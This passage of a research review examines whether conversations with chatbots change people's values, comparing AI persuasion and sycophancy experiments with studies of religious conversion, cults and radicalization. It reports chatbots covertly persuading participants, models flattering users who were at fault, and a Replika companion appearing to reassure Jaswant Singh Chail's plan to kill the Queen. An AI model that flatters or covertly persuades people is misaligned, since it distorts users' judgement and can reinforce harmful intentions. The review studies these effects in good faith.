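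Subtracting the average can mislead, though. Self-transcendence, which includes caring and tolerance, also appeared to fall, but people's actual ratings of the self-transcendence portraits had hardly changed, while their average rating of all the portraits had risen. Participants reported caring more about their own success, while their reported concern for other people stayed about the same.

By the next dilemma in the same session, which lasted about half an hour, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Rahman and colleagues think a conversation can temporarily make some values more prominent while a person is deciding what to do, but they do not claim to have changed anyone's lasting values. A brief shift could still matter if the person makes the decision during it.

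It is unclear why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, individualistic societies, but their experiment was not designed to test that explanation. Talking with a model also took longer than reading the text, by about four minutes at the median, so the extra time spent thinking may have contributed. Participants used words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, but neither this borrowing nor their opinion of the model explained who shifted.

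### Cases and priorities

The three experiments differ in what participants judged, whether a model argued for a position, and whether the later questions were about the same cases as the conversation. The table covers only the first of Lyu and colleagues' two studies because the second had no follow-up.

| Experiment | What it measured | Did the model take a side? | Last measurement | Same cases as in the conversation? |
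|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on particular acts | Yes, secretly | After two weeks | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Style of moral reasoning | Yes, through its principles | After two weeks | Yes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | No | At the next dilemma | No |

A verdict can change without any change in values, because it also depends on what a person thinks happened. The scenario "A manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance" omits most of the relevant details. To make participants more lenient, the Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the damage could be undone. To make them stricter, it was instructed to bring up foreseeable harm and the number of people affected. Someone who imagines that the manager's family pressured him is judging a milder act by the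 same standard. The nurse who came to support the carbon tax after learning about the rebate also changed her view without changing her values.

The punishment ratings fit this reading better than a change of values. If participants had come to care more about fairness, they should also have wanted unfair people punished more harshly. The persuasive chatbot had a modest overall effect on punishment ratings right after the conversation, but the researchers detected none two weeks later. In a separate analysis, punishment ratings rose at the follow-up only for acts the chatbot had criticized. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot targeted only the immorality ratings, and that people decide about punishment separately.

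The acts were also poor examples of moral commitments. The researchers chose moderately immoral acts so that ratings could move either way, and people in a pilot study reported average confidence in their verdicts of only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Even on life-and-death dilemmas, 49 per cent of ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people again a week later, with no attempt at persuasion in between. A one-point change in a verdict after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that a value has changed.

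How a person reasons about right and wrong is closer to a moral commitment than an attitude is. Someone who holds that killing an innocent person is wrong, however many lives it saves, treats this as binding and may apply it to abortion, war and medicine. If a model permanently weakened that conviction, it would have changed something deeper than an attitude, even if the person still ranked security, achievement and kindness as before. The first study by Lyu and colleagues is the strongest evidence for such a change. This interpretation assumes that participants were applying a principle at the follow-up and not just remembering twenty answers.

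The effects still present after two weeks all concerned cases that people had already discussed. The one measure of goals in general returned to normal within the session. We would expect this if people remember the conclusions they reach with a chatbot but go on caring about the same things. However, the models in that experiment had instructions not to persuade anyone, so it cannot show how long the shift would have lasted if they had argued that success matters more than people think.

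## The case that deep change needs relationships and time: conversion, cults and radicalization

People do sometimes come to care about different things. In the 1970s, a young man with a good history degree from Cambridge gave up his career prospects to sell flowers in the street for a Korean religious leader he believed was the messiah. Researchers who study such cases mostly trace the new convictions to new friendships, shared practice and a place in a group. If they are right, a ten-minute chat is unlikely to change someone's values. They would expect a short-lived shift like the one Rahman and colleagues measured, which disappeared by the next dilemma.

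### Coming to believe what one's friends believe

In 1959 a Korean missionary arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest to recruit Americans to a sect that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) explains how the sect won its first American converts, using interviews and observation from inside the group. Lofland and Stark disguised the sect's name, but it was the Unification Church, whose members became known as Moonies after their leader, Sun Myung Moon. By mid-1963 the missionary's group had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them.

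Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of possible recruits:

1. The person has felt acute tension for a long time, usually over a frustrated ambition.
2. They understand their problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They find the ordinary churches inadequate and think of themselves as searching for something else.
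4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of college.
5. They form an emotional bond with a member, or already have one.
6. They have no close ties outside the group, or those ties do not get in the way.
7. They have daily contact with committed members.

Someone who meets every condition except daily contact becomes what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief but does nothing for the cause. Daily contact produces a total convert, who gives the cause time, money and labour. The missionary's first five recruits in America were verbal converts for many months. They became total converts only after she moved in with one couple among them, who lived a few dozen yards from two of the others.

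People often grew attached to the group before they believed its message. The missionary recalled that when she first joined the group in Korea she felt alive in its company, although she could not agree with its message "intellectually". Lofland and Stark conclude that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties to people outside the group could also lead someone to leave. A newly married student who had grown close to the group tearfully announced that he was leaving it for his wife's sake. He still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it.

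Lofland and Stark's account of conversion reverses the order in the expectancy-value model, where a person changes a belief and the attitude follows. But they derived their conditions for conversion from the same few converts whose behaviour they used the conditions to explain, so the good fit to those cases does not test the theory.

### Which conditions survived

Lofland and Stark's model became the most cited in research on conversion, according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, and other sociologists tested it on other groups. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) applied it to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll and tried to recruit everyone they knew. David Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He and Cynthia Phillips also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper,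 330 of which described how the person had joined.

Friends had recruited 58 per cent of these converts and relatives another 24 per cent. The evidence did not support most of the proposed background conditions for conversion. Only 22 per cent had looked at their problems in religious terms or been searching for a religion. Many reported earlier troubles, about three each on average, but so do many Americans who never join anything, and some converts recognized their troubles only after converting. One man recalled thinking he was "pretty cool" until he realized through chanting that he had been "a total loser".

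Members also did not have to give up outside ties. These often grew stronger, because the movement taught people to blame themselves for their quarrels and regarded every acquaintance as a future member. Snow and Phillips kept only two of the seven conditions, the emotional bond and intensive interaction. In Nichiren Shoshu, the recruiter usually provided both by answering the newcomer's questions, visiting them at home to correct their chanting and taking them out to recruit strangers.

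In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) argued more generally that whether a person joins a movement depends largely on whether they know someone in it and whether other commitments hold them back. Two people with the same grievances can therefore join different movements, or none, because they have different friends.

Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original one. Emotional bonds mattered in eight of the groups. Nine groups had intensive interaction, or at least intense involvement in the group's goals. The study of the tenth, the Mormons, had no evidence on this. Weak outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public regarded as deviant and that required members to abandon their former roles, such as Hare Krishna.

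Friendship may matter less to conversion than these figures suggest. People hear about most things through friends, and a study of converts alone leaves out people who were invited by friends but declined. Intensive contact may also matter less than it appears to, because someone who is already half convinced will choose to spend more time with believers.

Greil and Rudy also point out that many of these researchers never measured whether anyone's outlook had changed and treated joining as proof of conversion. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to the same assumption, because members of one group can differ in how, and how strongly, they are committed to it. Active members of a flying-saucer cult, for example, had persistent doubts about its teachings. The belief that relationships change values therefore rests partly on studies that did not measure values, as the election experiments with chatbots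 also did not.

In *Understanding Religious Conversion* (1993), the American psychologist of religion Lewis Rambo combined the social and personal sides of conversion and described seven stages. A woman in a religious town (context) might lose her husband (crisis), start reading about death (quest) and meet a member of a church (encounter). She might then attend for a year (interaction), be baptized (commitment) and find that her work and friendships have changed (consequences). Rambo does not insist on this order, and he sees converts as actively testing a faith as they go.

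For Rambo, interaction consists of relationships, rituals, rhetoric and roles. The experiments with chatbots have tested little besides rhetoric.

### The brainwashing dispute

Some psychiatrists and psychologists thought that cults had found a technique for overriding a person's judgement. If they were right, deep change might not need the person's cooperation, and a machine might be able to learn the technique.

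The idea came from studies of prisoners in communist China. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", and published the results in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He identified eight features of the environments that produced thought reform, including control of all communication, compulsory confession, a doctrine nobody may question and jargon that cuts off thought. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who worked with many former cult members, applied similar ideas to religious groups. In her account, a cult keeps recruits unaware that it is changing them step by step, controls their time and surroundings, makes them feel powerless, and rewards the new behaviour while punishing the old.

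Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the thesis on the Unification Church. By the mid-1970s, "deprogrammers" were telling parents that the church's techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible, and charging them large sums to kidnap their adult children. Barker lived in the church's centres and interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more. She also surveyed 224 British members and 217 workshop guests, according to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics.

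Her main evidence came from following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90 per cent did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the study, reported that 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

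The technique fails nine times in ten and wears off within two years for most of the people it works on, so it is neither irresistible nor irreversible. The American Psychological Association did not endorse the thesis either. In 1987 it declined to accept a report by a task force that Singer chaired, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

Singer's view is still defensible, because a method can be manipulative without working on everyone. Four full-time members from every hundred guests is also a lot for a weekend event. Critics of the church compared this figure with Billy Graham's Christian rallies, where about one person in a hundred answered the call to come forward, and then went home to the same job and family. However, the comparison overstates the technique's effect, because people who agree to spend two days with a sect are already more interested than the average person in a stadium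 crowd.

The London workshops may also have been milder than some in California, where recruiters often hid their connection with Moon. At some American workshops, organizers assigned each guest a long-standing member as a companion and forbade guests to share their doubts with one another. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki suggested that brainwashing serves to keep members rather than to recruit them, by making it unbearably hard to leave. Barker's figures are evidence against this for most British Moonies, but they don't rule it out for the few who stayed. They also don't apply to a group like Jim Jones's, which had moved to an isolated settlement in Guyana before more than 900 people died there in 1978. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes the deaths as mass suicide and murder.

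People on each side of the brainwashing debate had an interest in the answer. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, points out that the idea of brainwashing suited almost everyone except the members, because it relieved parents, converts and society of responsibility for what had happened. That helps explain its popularity but does not show that it was false. Barker thinks that neither total control nor a completely free choice explains why people joined.

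Relationships appear to have mattered even in the Chinese prisons. Lofland and Stark cite Edgar Schein's study of coercive persuasion there, which found that the strongest influence on a prisoner was his identification with a cellmate who was further along in his reform. Few of the Westerners Lifton interviewed kept their new convictions for long after leaving China and its controls.

A smaller American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), used psychological tests to measure social ties and beliefs separately in people attending the Unification Church's 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days, 71 per cent dropped out. Those who stayed had felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The 9 per cent who eventually joined accepted no more of the creed and felt no closer to the group than those who left later in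 the sequence, but they had weaker ties to people outside it.

Belief and warmth toward the group predicted who came back after a weekend, while ties to people outside the group distinguished those who joined from those who went home. But only about nine of the 104 guests in the study joined, so the difference could easily depend on a few individuals.

The message also mattered. In a later survey of the movement, *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) says that researchers have often overlooked how much its religious teaching attracted people. Converts were taught that all of history had been leading to the restoration of God's kingdom and that they could help bring it about.

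### What changes in a convert

*Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that conversion has very little effect on basic traits, such as how outgoing, anxious or conscientious a person is. But it can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life is for. A shy, orderly accountant who converts will probably remain shy and orderly, but she may start spending her evenings running a food bank and see that as the purpose of her life.

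Goals of this kind are values in Schwartz's sense, so this review is the clearest statement that values can change in adulthood. Its findings also mean a personality test would miss the change.

Much of the evidence consists of converts' descriptions of themselves before and after conversion. Snow and Phillips argue that converts rewrite their past to fit their new outlook, which would make the change look larger than it was. A convert who now sees his former life as selfish may have cared about other people all along. And since nobody assigned these people to convert, their goals may have changed first and led them to join the group.

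### Radical opinions and radical acts

Research on political extremism raises the same question about belief and commitment. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. It rejects the common assumption that a person adopts increasingly extreme ideas until he acts on them.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
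|---|---|---|
| Top | People who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence | Terrorists, who attack civilians |
| Third | People who justify violence for the cause | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
| Second | People who sympathize with the cause but not with violence | Activists, who support it legally |
| Base | People who do not care about the cause | People who do nothing for it |

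A person can skip levels in either pyramid, and having radical opinions does not imply taking radical action, or the reverse. Most people who think political violence is justified never commit any. Some people who do commit it joined a group because a brother or friend had, or because they wanted excitement or revenge, and adopted its ideology later. In their earlier work, McCauley and Moskalenko list love for someone already in the group among the ordinary routes into it.

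A chatbot that persuaded someone that violence was justified would move them up the opinion pyramid. That would be alarming, but they would still be far from carrying out an attack. Only people at the top of the pyramid have made violence a moral commitment.

In *The Three Pillars of Radicalization* (2019), the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues use three factors to explain what pushes a person toward violence. The *need* is a wish to matter, which often becomes urgent after a humiliation or a loss. The *narrative* is an account of how to satisfy that wish, for example by defending one's people against an enemy. The *network* consists of the people who treat the narrative as obviously true and honour those who act on it.

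In Kruglanski's theory, someone who has just lost his job and his standing might try to regain his sense of significance through violence or by coaching a football team, depending on what the people around him admire. He does not need a new terminal value to become violent, because he already wanted to matter. His idea of how to matter changes, and so does the weight he gives to mattering compared with safety, family and other people's lives. Kruglanski therefore leaves more room for changed beliefs than the sociologists of conversion do, but he expects the beliefs to take hold only where other people confirm them.

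### Two experiments with religion

Studies of converts and extremists share a weakness because people choose whom they spend time with. Two teams of economists avoided this problem with random assignment.

In *Randomizing Religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) studied a Protestant charity's programme for very poor families in the Philippines, with 6,276 households in 320 communities. The full programme was fifteen weekly meetings that combined lessons on Christian belief and values with lessons on health and earning a living. They randomly assigned communities to the full programme, the religious lessons alone, the practical lessons alone, or nothing.

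Six months after the programme ended, people who had received the religious lessons were more religious and had higher household incomes than comparable people who had not. They were no more satisfied with life and rated their own economic position lower. Thirty months after the programme ended, they were no longer more religious than the comparison group, but they were still more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic.

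In that last result, people's religious identification outlasted the fervour that might have produced it, which doesn't fit the simple view that identity lies deepest and is therefore hardest to change. One explanation is that people had joined a new congregation, whose members kept treating them as Protestants after their enthusiasm cooled. The experiment can't confirm this, because a local pastor taught the religious lessons, so the households received a doctrine and a relationship together. It does show that fifteen weeks of meetings can still affect some people's religious affiliation more than two years later.

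*Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) uses a visa lottery in Pakistan to study the effects of the pilgrimage to Mecca. More Pakistanis apply to make the pilgrimage than can go, so the government allocates some of the visas by lottery. The researchers surveyed about 1,600 applicants to the 2006 lottery several months after the pilgrims had returned.

Pilgrims prayed and fasted more, and relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. They also expressed more belief in equality and harmony between ethnic groups, between Islamic sects and between religions, and were more supportive of girls' education and of women working. They were no more hostile to non-Muslims. The researchers attribute the tolerance mainly to contact with Muslims from around the world rather than to religious instruction, because the pilgrims had gained little formal knowledge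 of Islam. This explanation is plausible, but the lottery assigned the whole journey, so it cannot isolate the effect of contact.

The applicants were already devout enough to want to go, so the pilgrimage did not convert them. It seems to have led them to regard more people as equals, which is closer to a value such as tolerance than any single policy opinion is. This took only weeks, so deep change may depend less on how long an experience lasts than on how fully it occupies a person's days and who else is there.

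### The ingredients, and what a chatbot can supply

The models disagree about which conditions are necessary. Together they give the following list.

| Ingredient | Where it comes from | What a conversational AI has or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An unmet need or a crisis | Lofland and Stark, Rambo, Kruglanski; Snow and Phillips doubt that it is necessary | The person brings it. A chatbot is available when the crisis comes, at any hour. |
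| A narrative that makes sense of the person's life | Rambo, Kruglanski | Has it. A model can apply almost any outlook to the details a person gives. |
| An emotional bond | Lofland and Stark, Snow and Phillips | Has it in part. Some users grow attached to chatbots, but the chatbot has not given up a career or a family for the cause. |
| Intensive contact over weeks or months | Lofland and Stark, Snow and Phillips | Could supply it, though the persuasion experiments lasted minutes or, at most, a few sessions. |
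| Shared practice and a role to play | Rambo | Mostly lacks it. A chatbot can suggest a prayer or a task but cannot kneel beside anyone. |
| A group that recognizes the person as a member | Kruglanski, Snow and Phillips | Lacks it, but can direct people to a group that exists. |
| Weak ties to outsiders who disagree | Lofland and Stark, mainly for stigmatized groups | Cannot cut those ties, though it may take up time that a lonely person would otherwise spend with others. |
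| Control of the person's surroundings | Lifton, Singer | Lacks it. The user can close the window. |

A short conversation with a stranger's chatbot supplies only one item on this list, the narrative, though it does that well. Such conversations change opinions more reliably than values, which fits these models of conversion but fits equally well with the view that AI changes only beliefs and attitudes. The two views differ on what would happen if the contact continued. If AI changes only beliefs and attitudes, a hundred conversations should leave a person better or worse informed but with the same goals. The research on conversion suggests that regular contact could also change the person's goals, if they come to trust the chatbot and organize part of their life around it.

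An experiment could separate the effect of a bond with a chatbot from the effect of belonging to a group. Some people would talk daily with a model that expresses a consistent moral outlook, and others would do the same but also meet one another every week. If people in both conditions changed how they ranked their values, a group would not be necessary. If only those who met did, the chatbot's role would have been roughly that of the sect's literature.

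## Long-term conversation with AI companions and flattering chatbots

Twelve per cent of American teenagers and more than 20 per cent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support, according to surveys cited in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Some people use companion apps such as Replika to create an artificial friend or partner to talk to. Conversations like these could provide an emotional bond and months of contact, both of which researchers consider important in religious conversion.

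Chatbots tend to agree with users and praise their actions, which researchers call *sycophancy*. They usually have no doctrine to pass on, unlike the missionary in Lofland and Stark's study, who wanted her friends to accept her sect's doctrine. If people come to accept their friends' opinions, a friend who always agrees with them should make them surer of the opinions they already have.

### One conversation with a flatterer

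Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this flattery is. They gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged the writer of every post to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of the posts.

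The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing.

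People who discussed their own quarrels with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who used the disapproving one, and were half a point less willing to make amends. The differences were larger for imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, half of the participants who had used the approving chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had used the disapproving one.

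These differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism, because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering and neutral chatbots in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not contradict each other. But much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from criticism making people more willing to apologize.

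Someone who decides she owes her sister no apology has made a moral judgement about one quarrel, and she may value her family as much as before. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants may therefore have judged the same act by the same standards while considering less of the situation.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their views on topics such as gun control and abortion, and their certainty about those views. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that validated their view, challenged it or had no special instructions. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the flattering chatbot raised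 extremity (how far an attitude lies from neutral) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. The chatbot without special instructions did not detectably raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

The third experiment tested the effects of flattery and facts separately. People held more extreme attitudes after talking with the agreeable chatbot than with the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

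The expectancy-value model gives the same result without any change in values. If the nurse who opposes the carbon tax hears about two more bad consequences and no good ones, her total falls from −2 to perhaps −4.

One-sided examples can also make people more confident about non-political questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines how people judge a guess about a hidden rule for numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers". If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12, the person will become more confident in it, even though these examples fit both rules. A random example such as 3, 8, 11 would reveal the mistake. Among 105 people who used a standard version of GPT, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (d = 0.24). Each example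 was accurate, so a chatbot can mislead people this way without stating anything false.

### Trials that lasted weeks

In an early week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring.

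*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conditions were split equally between text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice. Within each format, some people chose their own topics, some received an impersonal topic each day, and some received a personal one, such as what they were most grateful for in life.

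The trial had four main outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- time and contact with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, including distress at being without it, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life, from 1 to 5

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the same four outcomes as preregistered. None of them concerns values, moral views or religious belief.

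By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so it may be that people who are becoming lonelier talk to a chatbot more.

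Most participants did not become attached to the chatbot the way converts become attached to a religious group. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. A guest at a Unification Church residential weekend would have spent more time than that with members by the end of the first evening.

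Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial (2026) came closer to the conditions for conversion. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI conversations or had twelve sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. In each session, which lasted 7 to 20 turns, participants discussed a possibly unwise personal choice they had made or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

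People who used the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. On average, they felt 0.13 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.56 points less in the neutral group. They also came closer than the neutral group to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice, a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

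They were also a little less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, but they spent as much time with them. Weak outside ties matter in some conversion studies, and here people kept their ties but found them slightly less rewarding. The effect on whom people wanted to ask for advice was no larger among those with weaker social networks, although conversion research suggests they would be the most susceptible.

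The researchers found no evidence of wider changes in the person. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group showed no detectable difference in intellectual humility (d = 0.01), in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06), or in certainty about their own perspective. The self-comparison result differs from that of Rathje and colleagues, who found that flattering chatbots inflated people's opinion of themselves, though they measured this after a brief conversation.

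The article reports no outcome on values, moral views or religious belief, although the flattering chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice in the other conditions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single conversation moved value priorities toward personal goals for less than half an hour. Measuring values after twelve sessions of self-focused advice could have shown whether repetition makes such a shift last. Ibrahim and colleagues cite other trials of similar length, but for effects on well-being.

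So the effect of weeks of conversation on people's values is unknown. These trials also could not fully test the conversion models, because none of the chatbots expressed a moral outlook of its own from one session to the next.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He wore a metal mask, carried a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had been talking for three weeks to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on Replika. Mr Justice Hilliard (2023) set out the evidence in *R v Chail* when he sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

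| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail plans to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar |
| February to April | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them in order to get near the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells the chatbot he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
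| 11 December | He says he will probably die; the chatbot replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks whether he can act earlier than planned; the chatbot reassures him |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day; the chatbot replies that it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

The chatbot cannot have given Chail his goal, because he had already been pursuing it for most of a year, but it may have strengthened his resolve. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's psychiatrist, did not think Chail was psychotic, but he agreed that the app's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

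The conversations did give Chail one new reason to go ahead. He came to believe that Sarai was an angel who spoke to him through the app and that he would join her after death, and he told Brown that this was "quite a big motivating factor". Hilliard found that the belief was a delusion. It changed what Chail expected after death, which could make dying more attractive to a lonely person without giving him a new value. He had also seen and heard imaginary figures since childhood, so the app may have changed the form of an experience he already had.

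In Kruglanski and his colleagues' theory of radicalization, people come to accept a violent narrative when others confirm it. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, his chatbot. Sarai may have been the nearest thing he had to an approving group, though he had made his plan and bought his weapon without one.

The chatbot that appears to have encouraged Chail's attack also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and realized that he was not a killer. He gave this account two months later, before he had received any antipsychotic medication, but Hilliard accepted it. One might expect software that responds supportively to each message, without following any plan, to both encourage an attack and help stop it.

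### From single cases to causes

Other people have also reportedly developed or deepened such beliefs while talking to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite well-known cases in which flattery reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, and a 2026 study by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from "delusional spirals". Chail told doctors he had been chosen for a special purpose, so his beliefs were both spiritual and mission-like.

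A well-documented case proves that a person can hold a delusion about a chatbot and act on it. We can't use such cases to estimate how often this happens, because court judgments don't cover the users who were unaffected. Suppose ten million people use a companion app, and two in every 10,000 of them would develop psychosis in a given year whether or not they used it. There would be 2,000 cases among the app's users that year even if the app were harmless, and some of those people would talk to it about their delusions.

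A single case also cannot establish the cause. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas, through a gradual process that could have begun as early as September, well before he joined Replika. Isolation and depression might lead a person to use a chatbot and also make them ill. Complete chat logs would help researchers see whether an idea first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. They would still need to compare chatbot users with similar people who did not use a chatbot to find out how many would have become ill anyway.

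Researchers can at least use mathematical models to test whether the suspected process makes sense. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which the user updates every belief perfectly rationally. The user suggests a hunch, such as a secret pattern in stock market data, and the chatbot affirms it. The user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. Even this user can end up in a delusional spiral, so neither gullibility nor mental illness is necessary in principle. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users. The spiral begins with the user's own idea and ends with a false belief about the world, and what the user wants need not change at any stage.

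### Reinforcement and new values

In the experiments with flattering chatbots, people became more extreme in views they already held. Chail, too, had formed his purpose before he used the app. Such reinforcement can leave a group's average unchanged. Suppose half of a group rates gun control at 70 out of 100 and the other half at 30. If flattery moves them to 73 and 27, everyone has become more extreme, but the average is still 50. A chatbot that converted people to a new position would move the average. A study of values that compared only the averages of two groups could therefore miss reinforcement.

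Reinforcement can still change a person's value priorities. A man might care about both his career and his children, and ask a chatbot each evening whether he was right to stay late at work. If it always approves, he may eventually rank achievement above his family and live differently, without having acquired a new value. Longer use could make this more likely, since researchers at Penn State found that chatbots mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation.

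Repeating the three-week trial and giving participants Schwartz's questionnaire before and after would show whether this happens. If flattery reinforces values, each person's top-ranked values at the start should rise further, so the values that rise would differ from person to person. If a chatbot converts people to its own moral outlook, the same value should rise in all of them, even those who had ranked it low.

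## Whether the questionnaires detect a change of values

After discussing a job offer with a chatbot for ten minutes, a woman may rate achievement higher on a values questionnaire than she did before. Success may now matter more to her in life generally, the job may still be on her mind, or she may have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Her rating would be the same in each case, so it is consistent both with the view that AI can change values and with the view that it changes only beliefs and attitudes.

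### Values that come to mind and values that last

Psychologists distinguish how important a value is to someone from whether it is *activated*, or present in their mind, at a given moment. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, give the example of a song or film that activates hedonism in a person who normally cares little about pleasure. If researchers question her straight afterwards, she will probably rate pleasure higher than usual. A lasting change requires her to build a new way of interpreting events and connect it with her existing outlook. Russo and colleagues think this is more likely when an experience is gradual and repeated.

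A few pictures can be enough to activate a value. In an experiment described by Russo and colleagues, Ye and Ng showed 179 students in China ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures increased the importance of personal values such as achievement and independence (d = 0.40), and the Chinese pictures increased the importance of social values such as tradition and caring (d = 0.43). The conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had effects of 0.37 to 0.51. The comparison is rough because Ye and Ng had no group that saw neutral pictures. But if ten pictures can change the ratings this much, a similar change right after a conversation is poor evidence that values have changed lastingly. Rahman and colleagues interpret their result as activation.

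Answers can also depend on what people were thinking about just before the questionnaire. Seligman and Katz, whose theory Russo and colleagues summarize, argued that people rank their values one way in the abstract and re-rank them when a particular issue comes up. Someone who generally puts protecting nature first may put it second when thinking about a factory that employs half the town. A questionnaire that follows a dilemma may therefore record the ranking for that dilemma. To measure the general ranking, researchers need to ask when the person is thinking about something else.

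### How much people's answers change anyway

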